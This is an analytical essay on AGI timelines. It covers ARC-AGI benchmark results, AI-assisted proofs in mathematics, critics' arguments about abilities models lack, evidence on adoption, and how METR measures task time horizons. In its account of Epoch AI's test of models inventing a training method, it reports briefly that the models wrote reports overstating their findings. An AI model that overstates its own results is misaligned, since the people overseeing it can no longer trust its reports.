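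The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. But as with the earlier versions, cheaper systems soon followed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard by running an openly available model on a single graphics processor for nine hours. Frieder designed the agents for the contest, so some of their success came from human knowledge of what the games would be like.

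### Chollet's reading of the scores

Chollet credits the later progress to reasoning at test time and does not think larger models alone would have achieved it. *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) states in its abstract that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In spring 2026, Chollet and the other designers of ARC-AGI-3 argued that test-time reasoning works only in fields that the model already knows well and where it gets exact feedback during training on whether its answers are right. They pointed out that people can reason about subjects they know little about.

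GPT-6 Astra's results are awkward for the first condition, because nobody could have known the rules of the private games. The model had probably practised exploring other games, but it would still have had to carry over a general method of exploring. In a post that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization, but did not call it AGI. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world often has neither. The foundation had also warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

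ARC Prize is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can create new ideas. Some observers see this as moving the goalposts. A participant in the same forum thread predicted that models would do well on ARC-AGI-3, that Chollet would say companies had gamed the test, and that he would release a fourth version. The participant was right about the scores and the new version, but wrong about what Chollet would say.

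ARC Prize says it looks for whatever gap remains between AI and people, so it will make new tests for as long as it can find one. A low score on the newest ARC test is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far away. The designers chose the tasks because current models fail at them, and they would do the same a year before AGI. How quickly models close the gap is more informative. Models took five years to pass 80% on the first version, about a year on the second, and less than six months on the third in the adapted setup. Three cases are too few for a reliable trend, especially since companies paid more attention to each new version, but they don't support the idea that models cannot handle new kinds of puzzle.

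### New results in mathematics

Research mathematics is in one respect a better test than puzzles, because the training data can't contain a solution to a problem nobody has solved. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous old problem about networks, by July 2026, although it scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3 that month. Larger results followed in the autumn.

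**The Riemann hypothesis.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, chose the problem and guided the approach. Claude did a growing share of the work, and Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both results by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and also checked a second version of only 76,000 lines. The published accounts of the collaboration do not allow a precise division of the credit.

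**The Navier–Stokes equations.** The open question about these equations was whether a smooth fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. People chose the problem and set up the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup without any outside force. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) covers this proof and a similar one for the related Euler equations, which they wrote with Matei Coiculescu. AI contributed heavily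 to both proofs.

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube, and mathematicians also study polyhedra in many dimensions. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture said that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron, with a length that is at most a polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. People posed the question and worked on it for decades, and Francisco Santos disproved a stricter version in 2010. In November, OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof of the polynomial version, which passed the Lean checker. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), describes the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimization. OpenAI released an AI solution to the other on the same day.

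### Which forms of the objection survive

These proofs show that models can do more than reproduce solutions they have seen, because nobody had written the proofs down before. The Hirsch disproof and Astra's results on games with unknown rules each make it very hard to defend the more careful objection that models can handle only small variations on known problems.

Proofs by models and by people all recombine known definitions and techniques, in a broad enough sense of "recombine", so a critic can still describe each model's proof this way. But if "recombination" covers everything from copying a textbook to proving the Riemann hypothesis, the description doesn't identify anything models can't do, and it gives no reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

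Chollet's claim about efficiency still holds, at least for mathematics. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used about a century of computer time in total, on top of what the models had learned in training. By Chollet's definition, a proof found this way may show great skill without showing great intelligence. But to conclude that models will fail at new tasks, a critic must also assume that inefficient learners fail at them. In mathematics they did not, because OpenAI could pay for the extra computing and a program could pick out the successful attempt. The assumption is more plausible where practice is scarce or mistakes are expensive.

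The mathematical results also provide little evidence about whether AI can find questions worth asking, because people had already identified every one of these problems as important, sometimes more than a century earlier, and had stated them precisely. And the results don't show how AI will do in fields where nobody can check an answer automatically. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus accepts that the model is a real advance but expects it to be at its best where answers can be checked, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

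### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on a task closer to open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked them to invent a better way to train AI and compared their results with the improvement from a method that human researchers had recently devised. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen that method, and each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their findings.

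This is a real failure. Cost is a more likely explanation than the lack of a checkable answer, which doesn't apply here because an experiment can measure whether a training method works. A model that works with Lean can retry a proof step thousands of times, but testing an idea about training requires a training run, so a few thousand dollars buys a limited number of attempts. A researcher with few attempts needs good judgement about which ideas to try, which is close to what Chollet means by efficiency.

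The comparison sets a high bar for the models, because the human method became the standard by working, and many researchers had presumably tried other ideas that failed. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have achieved much less than the full gain. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but didn't fully match the method. Those models had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weak evidence about their ability to invent. Any test of this kind becomes outdated once newer models have been trained on the answer.

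In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents whole research projects based on two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a tiny sample, and these researchers may have been stricter because they were judging rival answers to their own questions. Human researchers also have many papers rejected. Still, the combination of sound engineering and unconvincing research fits Epoch AI's finding, and it is what one would expect if models are better at carrying out a well-defined plan than at deciding what would count as an interesting result.

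Neither study tested the strongest models of December 2026, and o3's 3% is a reason not to treat a low score as a lasting limit. How much the studies matter to a forecaster depends on the definition of AGI. Most jobs don't require inventing a training method, but nearly all professional work involves some decisions that nobody can check quickly or cheaply. If models remain weak at those decisions, they could keep solving famous math problems for some time before they met a definition of AGI based on work, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's.

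## The argument that an essential ability is still missing

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering on a research project but still wrote an unconvincing paper, which raises the question of what they lack. Several prominent AI researchers each name an ability that people have and language models don't, and argue that more training of the present kind will not supply it. Their arguments do not depend on whether models understand anything. These objections deserve forecasters' attention because the abilities matter in ordinary jobs. But they imply a late date for AGI only if the missing ability will also be slow to arrive, and the critics have said much less about that.

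### Learning on the job

A new employee is often of little use for the first few months and becomes valuable by learning how the company works. Language models lack this ability, which researchers call continual learning, because their weights normally stay fixed after release. During a session, a model can use anything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but the next session starts again from the same weights.

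Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the case in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. If he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its later suggestions improved, but when the session ended it lost what it had learned. Leaving written notes for the next session did not solve the problem. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, a method by which he thinks nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions were.

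Developers can train a model on any particular skill, but jobs contain too many skills to train one at a time. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a network could easily learn this. Patel answers that the network would need new training for the way each laboratory prepares its slides, and then for the next small task, while a person learns these things without special training.

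Patel also notes that AI companies pay for training exercises in web browsing and Excel, which he argues would be pointless if their models were about to learn such things for themselves. This is weak evidence, because a company that expected AGI in two years would probably still buy the same exercises to have a product to sell in the meantime.

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, suggested that the missing process might resemble what happens during sleep, when a person's brain turns some of its record of the day's events into lasting changes. Models have no such step. Patel compared how much models store per token of what they read in training and in a session. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits per training token. Each token in its context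 window takes up about 320 kilobytes of working memory, 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than knowledge, but they fit Karpathy's observation that models answer questions about a book far better when the chapter is in the context window.

Karpathy has since changed his mind about part of this. In October 2025 he called the output of coding agents "slop" and thought it would take about a decade to make agents work like employees. By February 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Interviewer Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* presents this as part of a wider shift back towards early dates for AGI. But Karpathy's post is about programming and does not mention continual learning. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming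 is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*, he still thought the agents needed human judgement and direction. The reversal shows that agents could improve dramatically without continual learning, which counts against the view that its absence was the main obstacle in software.

### Experience and the physical world

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, while an intelligent agent learns what will happen if it acts. An agent that predicts an outcome can compare the prediction with the result and correct itself. Sutton holds that a model trained to imitate has no goal, so it cannot find out in ordinary use that it said the wrong thing. Training it on more text would not solve this problem, because it would still be learning only to imitate.

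Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does supply a goal. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because its rules are known and a system can work out the consequences, whereas in the real world it has to learn the consequences of its actions. He drew this distinction more than a year before the Riemann proof, so the proof does not count against him.

In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed say they do not expect simulated practice to fill the gap, because the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator and contains many other agents. Whatever a system learns in advance will therefore be a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton thinks skilled use of language is about a quarter of intelligence.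 He also said that nobody in the field had built a system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he expected someone to find a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one, since it learned models of Go, chess and Atari games and used them to plan. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered for itself, is harder to dismiss.

Yann LeCun also wants systems that predict the results of their actions, but he puts more weight on the physical world. At Brown University in April 2026 he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world, s, and an action it might take, a, and predicts the state that would follow:

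s′ = f(s, a)

A system with a good model f can predict the results of possible actions and choose the action with the best predicted result. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun said that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". 凤凰网 reports that in Seoul that October, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

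LeCun has not moved. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November that he still thinks training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence. In earlier talks he supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

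That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. But people who are blind from birth receive no visual data and still become lawyers and programmers, so the volume of that data cannot be what matters. They do learn about the world through touch and movement, so a weaker form of the objection remains. Developers of leading models also use data other than text.

LeCun's claim about agents has also held up poorly outside robotics. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, which would be very hard without predicting each move's effect. The claim still looks strong for robots, but how much that matters depends on the definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical.

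### Rules and generalization

Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks need help from symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols. A calculator program, for example, has a rule for addition that works for any two numbers, while a network that has learned addition from examples becomes less reliable as the numbers get longer. Training on more examples helps the network add longer numbers reliably, but Marcus thinks it still doesn't learn the general rule.

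Koplow and colleagues' logic problems are good evidence for this. Models nearly always failed the long ones on their own but nearly always solved them by running code. Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that recent gains came partly from tools such as code interpreters. A Python interpreter is a symbolic system, and so is the Lean checker used for the Riemann proof. On this view, the industry has been building the hybrids that Marcus recommended while crediting larger networks for the gains.

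Marcus is right that something else was needed if "language model" means the network alone, though the products companies sell under that name gained the missing part without a change of direction. Either way, the hybrid now exists, so the need for one is no longer a reason to expect a delay. To defend a longer forecast, Marcus would have to argue that AGI needs a much closer combination than a network that calls a program, and that it will take a long time to build.

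Ilya Sutskever's objection carries particular weight because he co-founded OpenAI and did much to establish the belief in larger models. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models resemble the first, only more so. He suspected that developers make this worse by designing training exercises around the benchmarks. He also did not believe that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform everything.

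One possible reply is that people inherit most of their learning from evolution. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but argues that people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and that these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He infers that people have a better learning method. He also takes this as proof that such a method is possible, unless neurons do much more computing than researchers think.

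Sutskever's everyday example was a model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first. Karpathy dates the turning point for coding agents to a month later, so that failure is poor evidence of a lasting limit. Models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method, and that result fits Sutskever's view better.

These arguments are more useful than the parrot metaphor because they suggest observations that would count against them:

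| Missing ability | What would count against the objection |
|---|---|
| Learning on the job (Patel, Karpathy) | After six months with one employer, a model knows what the employer wants as well as a human colleague would |
| Learning from experience (Sutton) | A system built on a language model keeps getting better at a new job from the results of its own actions |
| A model of the physical world (LeCun) | A robot run by a language model learns an unfamiliar household job in a few hours |
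| Symbolic structure (Marcus) | A network without tools follows a rule correctly on cases far longer than any in its training |
| Efficient generalization (Sutskever) | A model masters a new field from about as many examples as a good student needs |

Patel proposed the first test and would bet at even odds that AI will pass it by 2032. His even-odds date is 2028 for a simpler test, in which AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. LeCun said in April that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

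### Engineering and workarounds

Models already have, to some degree, several of the abilities that critics call "missing". Replying to Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models could learn the same way through reinforcement learning, but Greenblatt thinks this currently works much worse because they are poor at judging their own work and learn too little from each example. Models can do both to some extent and are improving at both.

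Even if AI differs from people only in how fast it learns, the difference can still be disabling. One reader at Astral Codex Ten imagined an agent that learns a hundred times more slowly than a person. A manager who shows a new colleague something five or ten times would have to show the agent 500 to 1,000 times. Greenblatt argues that AI companies can make up for slow learning by teaching a model once and running many copies. That works well for skills that thousands of customers need, but not for one manager's preferences.

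Javed explains that the coding tool Cursor already collects data from many users and regularly updates the weights of its autocomplete model. He accepts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient, since anyone trying to teach the model something specific must compete with everyone else's data. Updating a private copy from one person's corrections causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the network already knew. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives, and keep adding new random units for the network to develop. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model this way from the start. If he is right, continual learning doesn't require a mysterious discovery, though it does require an expensive new training run.

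Others think models can do without continual learning. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, calls it, as Patel describes it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argues that a model with a well-organized record of Patel's past work could adapt quickly from its context window, and he expected this to feel like rapid learning by 2027. OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 supports him, because better memory settings raised the score a great deal without changing the weights. Patel reasonably objects that when he used Claude Code, it sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. Summaries probably work best in programming, where most of what matters is already written down.

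Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that even if models had stayed at their 2025 level, they would have transformed the economy, because people would have reorganized work around what the models could do. Patel guessed that such models would have displaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment. That would be an enormous change but well short of AGI under a definition based on work, so Mowshowitz's argument better supports claims about AI's effects than claims about when AGI will arrive.

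### Whether a new method would arrive in time

Suppose the critics are right and AGI needs a new method. Scott Alexander asks how long that should take, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. If the present falls at a random point between one breakthrough and the next, the chance that the next one comes within t years is

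P = t / (T + t)

Alexander dates language models and the transformer, the network design behind them, to 2017, and modern deep learning to 2010. Counting from 2026, the formula gives:

| Size of the breakthrough needed | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| As big as deep learning | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander stresses the first column. Someone who thinks AGI needs another breakthrough as big as the transformer should still give it a 25% chance of arriving within about three years. This is a good answer to people who think that needing a new paradigm means there is nothing to think about yet, but it doesn't rebut a sceptic who expects AGI around 2040, because that date is well within the table's range.

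The formula also uses no information about AI, and its result depends on which breakthrough T is measured from. If training models to reason at length counts as one, T is only two years and the median falls in 2028. And the next big breakthrough may not supply the missing ability.

There are better reasons to expect a new method soon. Alexander notes that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate. Sutskever observes that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 of the processors available in 2017, equivalent to perhaps two in 2025. Researchers can therefore show that a good idea works without a giant data centre. A reader replying to *Foom and Doom 1* estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later. But the same reader did not think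 that cheap computing and greater investment alone should put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

According to Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive said he would bet that researchers could still find a new architecture that improved on transformers as much as transformers improved on their predecessors. Marcus contrasts this with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Altman's tone has changed, but in the quoted remarks he predicts a large gain and does not say that AGI is impossible without it.

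Alexander also argues that needing a new method need not slow progress. In his view, AI companies have little reason to gamble on one while larger language models keep improving. If that improvement stopped, they would try the alternatives they already had, using existing data centres, and progress would resume after a few months. Javed is less optimistic. He expects any new approach to perform worse than existing models at first, and thinks the large companies are too tied to their products to accept that. A stall would weaken this obstacle, because the companies would have less to lose by switching. Alexander's estimate of a few months is still a guess, since it depends on one of the alternatives working.

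### AI as Normal Technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect, for a separate reason, that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganizing work around them. AI companies can speed up the early stages, but the later ones depend on how fast people, organizations and laws change.

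Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for slow adoption is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

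Patel calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope" for missing abilities. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI that could do a person's job would be easier to take on than a new employee because it could read all the company's messages and documents in minutes. This argument is persuasive for full AGI but weaker for systems that do part of a job well and leave a person to check and complete the rest. For those systems, missing abilities and slow adoption are hard to separate, because how much checking a company needs depends partly on how often the AI is wrong.

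### What AI has done to programmers' output

AI's economic effects should appear early in software development, since programmers adopted AI quickly and can test much of its work. In 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a strong reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

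METR's later estimates suggest a speedup instead. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR also warned that the later trial had become unreliable, because many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the true gain may well have been larger. The original slowdown is still a sound finding about early-2025 tools, but it is weak evidence about those of December 2026.

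*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This suggests that determined managers can speed up adoption a great deal. But developers who have to produce more may split their work into smaller changes, and a change can be useless without being bad enough to reverse.

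Measures closer to the finished product have risen much less. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases. Downloads did not rise to match. One explanation is that coding is only part of the work. If it takes up a share s of the effort behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the number of releases is multiplied by

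1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. On that assumption, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and get it approved. The calculation is only illustrative, since 180% was the largest increase and some of the extra code may have had little value.

A bottleneck like this delays the effects of AI, but it delays AGI only under some definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't require companies to reorganize around the system, so AGI could exist for years before it showed up in economic statistics. OpenAI's leaked agreement with Microsoft defines AGI by a profit threshold, so slow adoption would delay AGI itself under that definition.

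Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does apply to ability. They expect AI to learn some skills only through use in the real world, where experience builds slowly and mistakes can do serious harm, as happened with self-driving cars. Slow adoption would then slow learning, so the systems would take longer to become good enough for wide adoption. AI research itself is less exposed to this problem, because an AI company can put its own models to work as soon as it has trained them.

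## What capability trend lines measure

Forecasters who expect AGI soon usually get their dates by extending a measured trend, most often METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, but extending it to AGI requires a chain of inferences, some much stronger than others.

### From computing power to a date

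The chain starts with the computing that developers spend on pretraining. As they spend more, the model's prediction error falls along a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

L is the average penalty per token, the −log p that pretraining lowers, and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. L∞ is the penalty that would remain even with unlimited computing, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the constants a and b by fitting the formula to smaller training runs. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of the formula without L∞ and reported that b was about 0.05. At that rate, ten times as much computing lowers the penalty by 11%, and halving the penalty takes about a million times as much computing.

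The link between training computing and error is lawlike in that people have used it to make accurate predictions. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. But the constants in this relationship hold only for one training recipe, and a better recipe gives a lower error for the same computing.

Nobody has a comparable law for predicting skills from prediction error. The error is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Scoring can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because errors compound over a long answer. If all 20 tokens of an answer must be right, increasing the accuracy per token from 90% to 99% raises the score from 12% to 82%. The power law also describes only pretraining, not the gains from later reinforcement learning.

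Testers measure skills with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. The score depends on which tasks they chose. It also cannot exceed 100%, so a chart of scores flattens once models have solved the test, even if the models are still improving.

Finally, forecasters plot the scores against the models' release dates. The date stands in for everything developers changed between releases, including computing power, algorithms, data and post-training. A steady trend shows how fast all these have improved together, but no known law guarantees that it will continue.

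### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express what AI can do in a unit people understand. METR begins with a set of tasks whose results a program can score. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to training a classifier.

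METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and records how long they take. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate. Both the recorded times and the estimates are rough. Alexander Barry, in a note for METR (2026), calculated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

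Next, the AI attempts each task several times in a harness that gives it tools, and reviewers check its successes for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

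h₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A β of 0.6 roughly reproduces both, and implies these chances of success:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

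METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so the 17% in the last row comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, and the formula should be used with care. The shape also affects the headline figure, the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's performance. A few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

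The last step is to plot log h against release date. A straight line on this chart means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the calculation of h doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than a product of the method.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can work alone, as people often assume. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% chance of success also doesn't apply to every task individually. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the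 rest.

### How fast the line rises

The doubling time depends on which years a forecaster includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) compares results from the original 170 tasks with results from the enlarged set of 228:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
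| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months. The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused the oldest models' original scores instead of retesting them. In the other rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The faster recent trend appears with both sets of tasks, but its rate depends on which tasks METR chose and on a few models.

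On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

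The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's professionals were unusually fast or slow. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the errors grew with the length of the task, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. METR has little data to rule this out, because it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged set.

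### From sixteen hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

More long tasks would narrow the interval, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asks why METR had not paid for some. The post notes that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 shortest tasks, which shows almost nothing about the task length at which its success drops to 50%. METR staff replied that money was not the only obstacle. Timing people on the existing tasks had taken several researcher-years, and models had partly solved a new set of long tasks while METR and Epoch AI were still developing it.

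Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a working month. The number of doublings from 16 hours is

log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4

At 105 days per doubling, which is close to METR's recent estimates, this takes about 12 months. At seven months per doubling it takes about 24. The starting point matters as much as the rate:

| Horizon in spring 2026 | Doublings needed | At 105 days each | At seven months each |
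|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |

These dates run from autumn 2026 to autumn 2028, and all assume that the exponential trend continues. The original paper's long-run trend gave a date of 2030.

GPT-6 Astra provides a rough check on the two doubling times. If its horizon is about 40 hours, that is 1.3 doublings from Mythos's 16 hours, which would take four and a half months at 105 days per doubling, or about nine months at seven months per doubling. OpenAI released Astra in September, roughly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the faster rate fits better. This is modest evidence, because METR used different tasks for Astra and 16 hours was a lower estimate for Mythos.

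### What a horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are much tidier than most work. They come with full instructions, don't require knowledge of a particular company, and have an answer that a program can score. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would often be faster. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that recent agents wrote and that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

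Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In another note for METR (2026), Kwa writes that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in a real kitchen, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about two minutes. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields. A field that grows at the same rate but starts 40 to 100 times lower is about five to seven doublings behind, which would be a delay of roughly two years at 105 days per doubling or three to four years at seven months. But nobody has measured a horizon for most occupations, and the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time predicted AI's success poorly.

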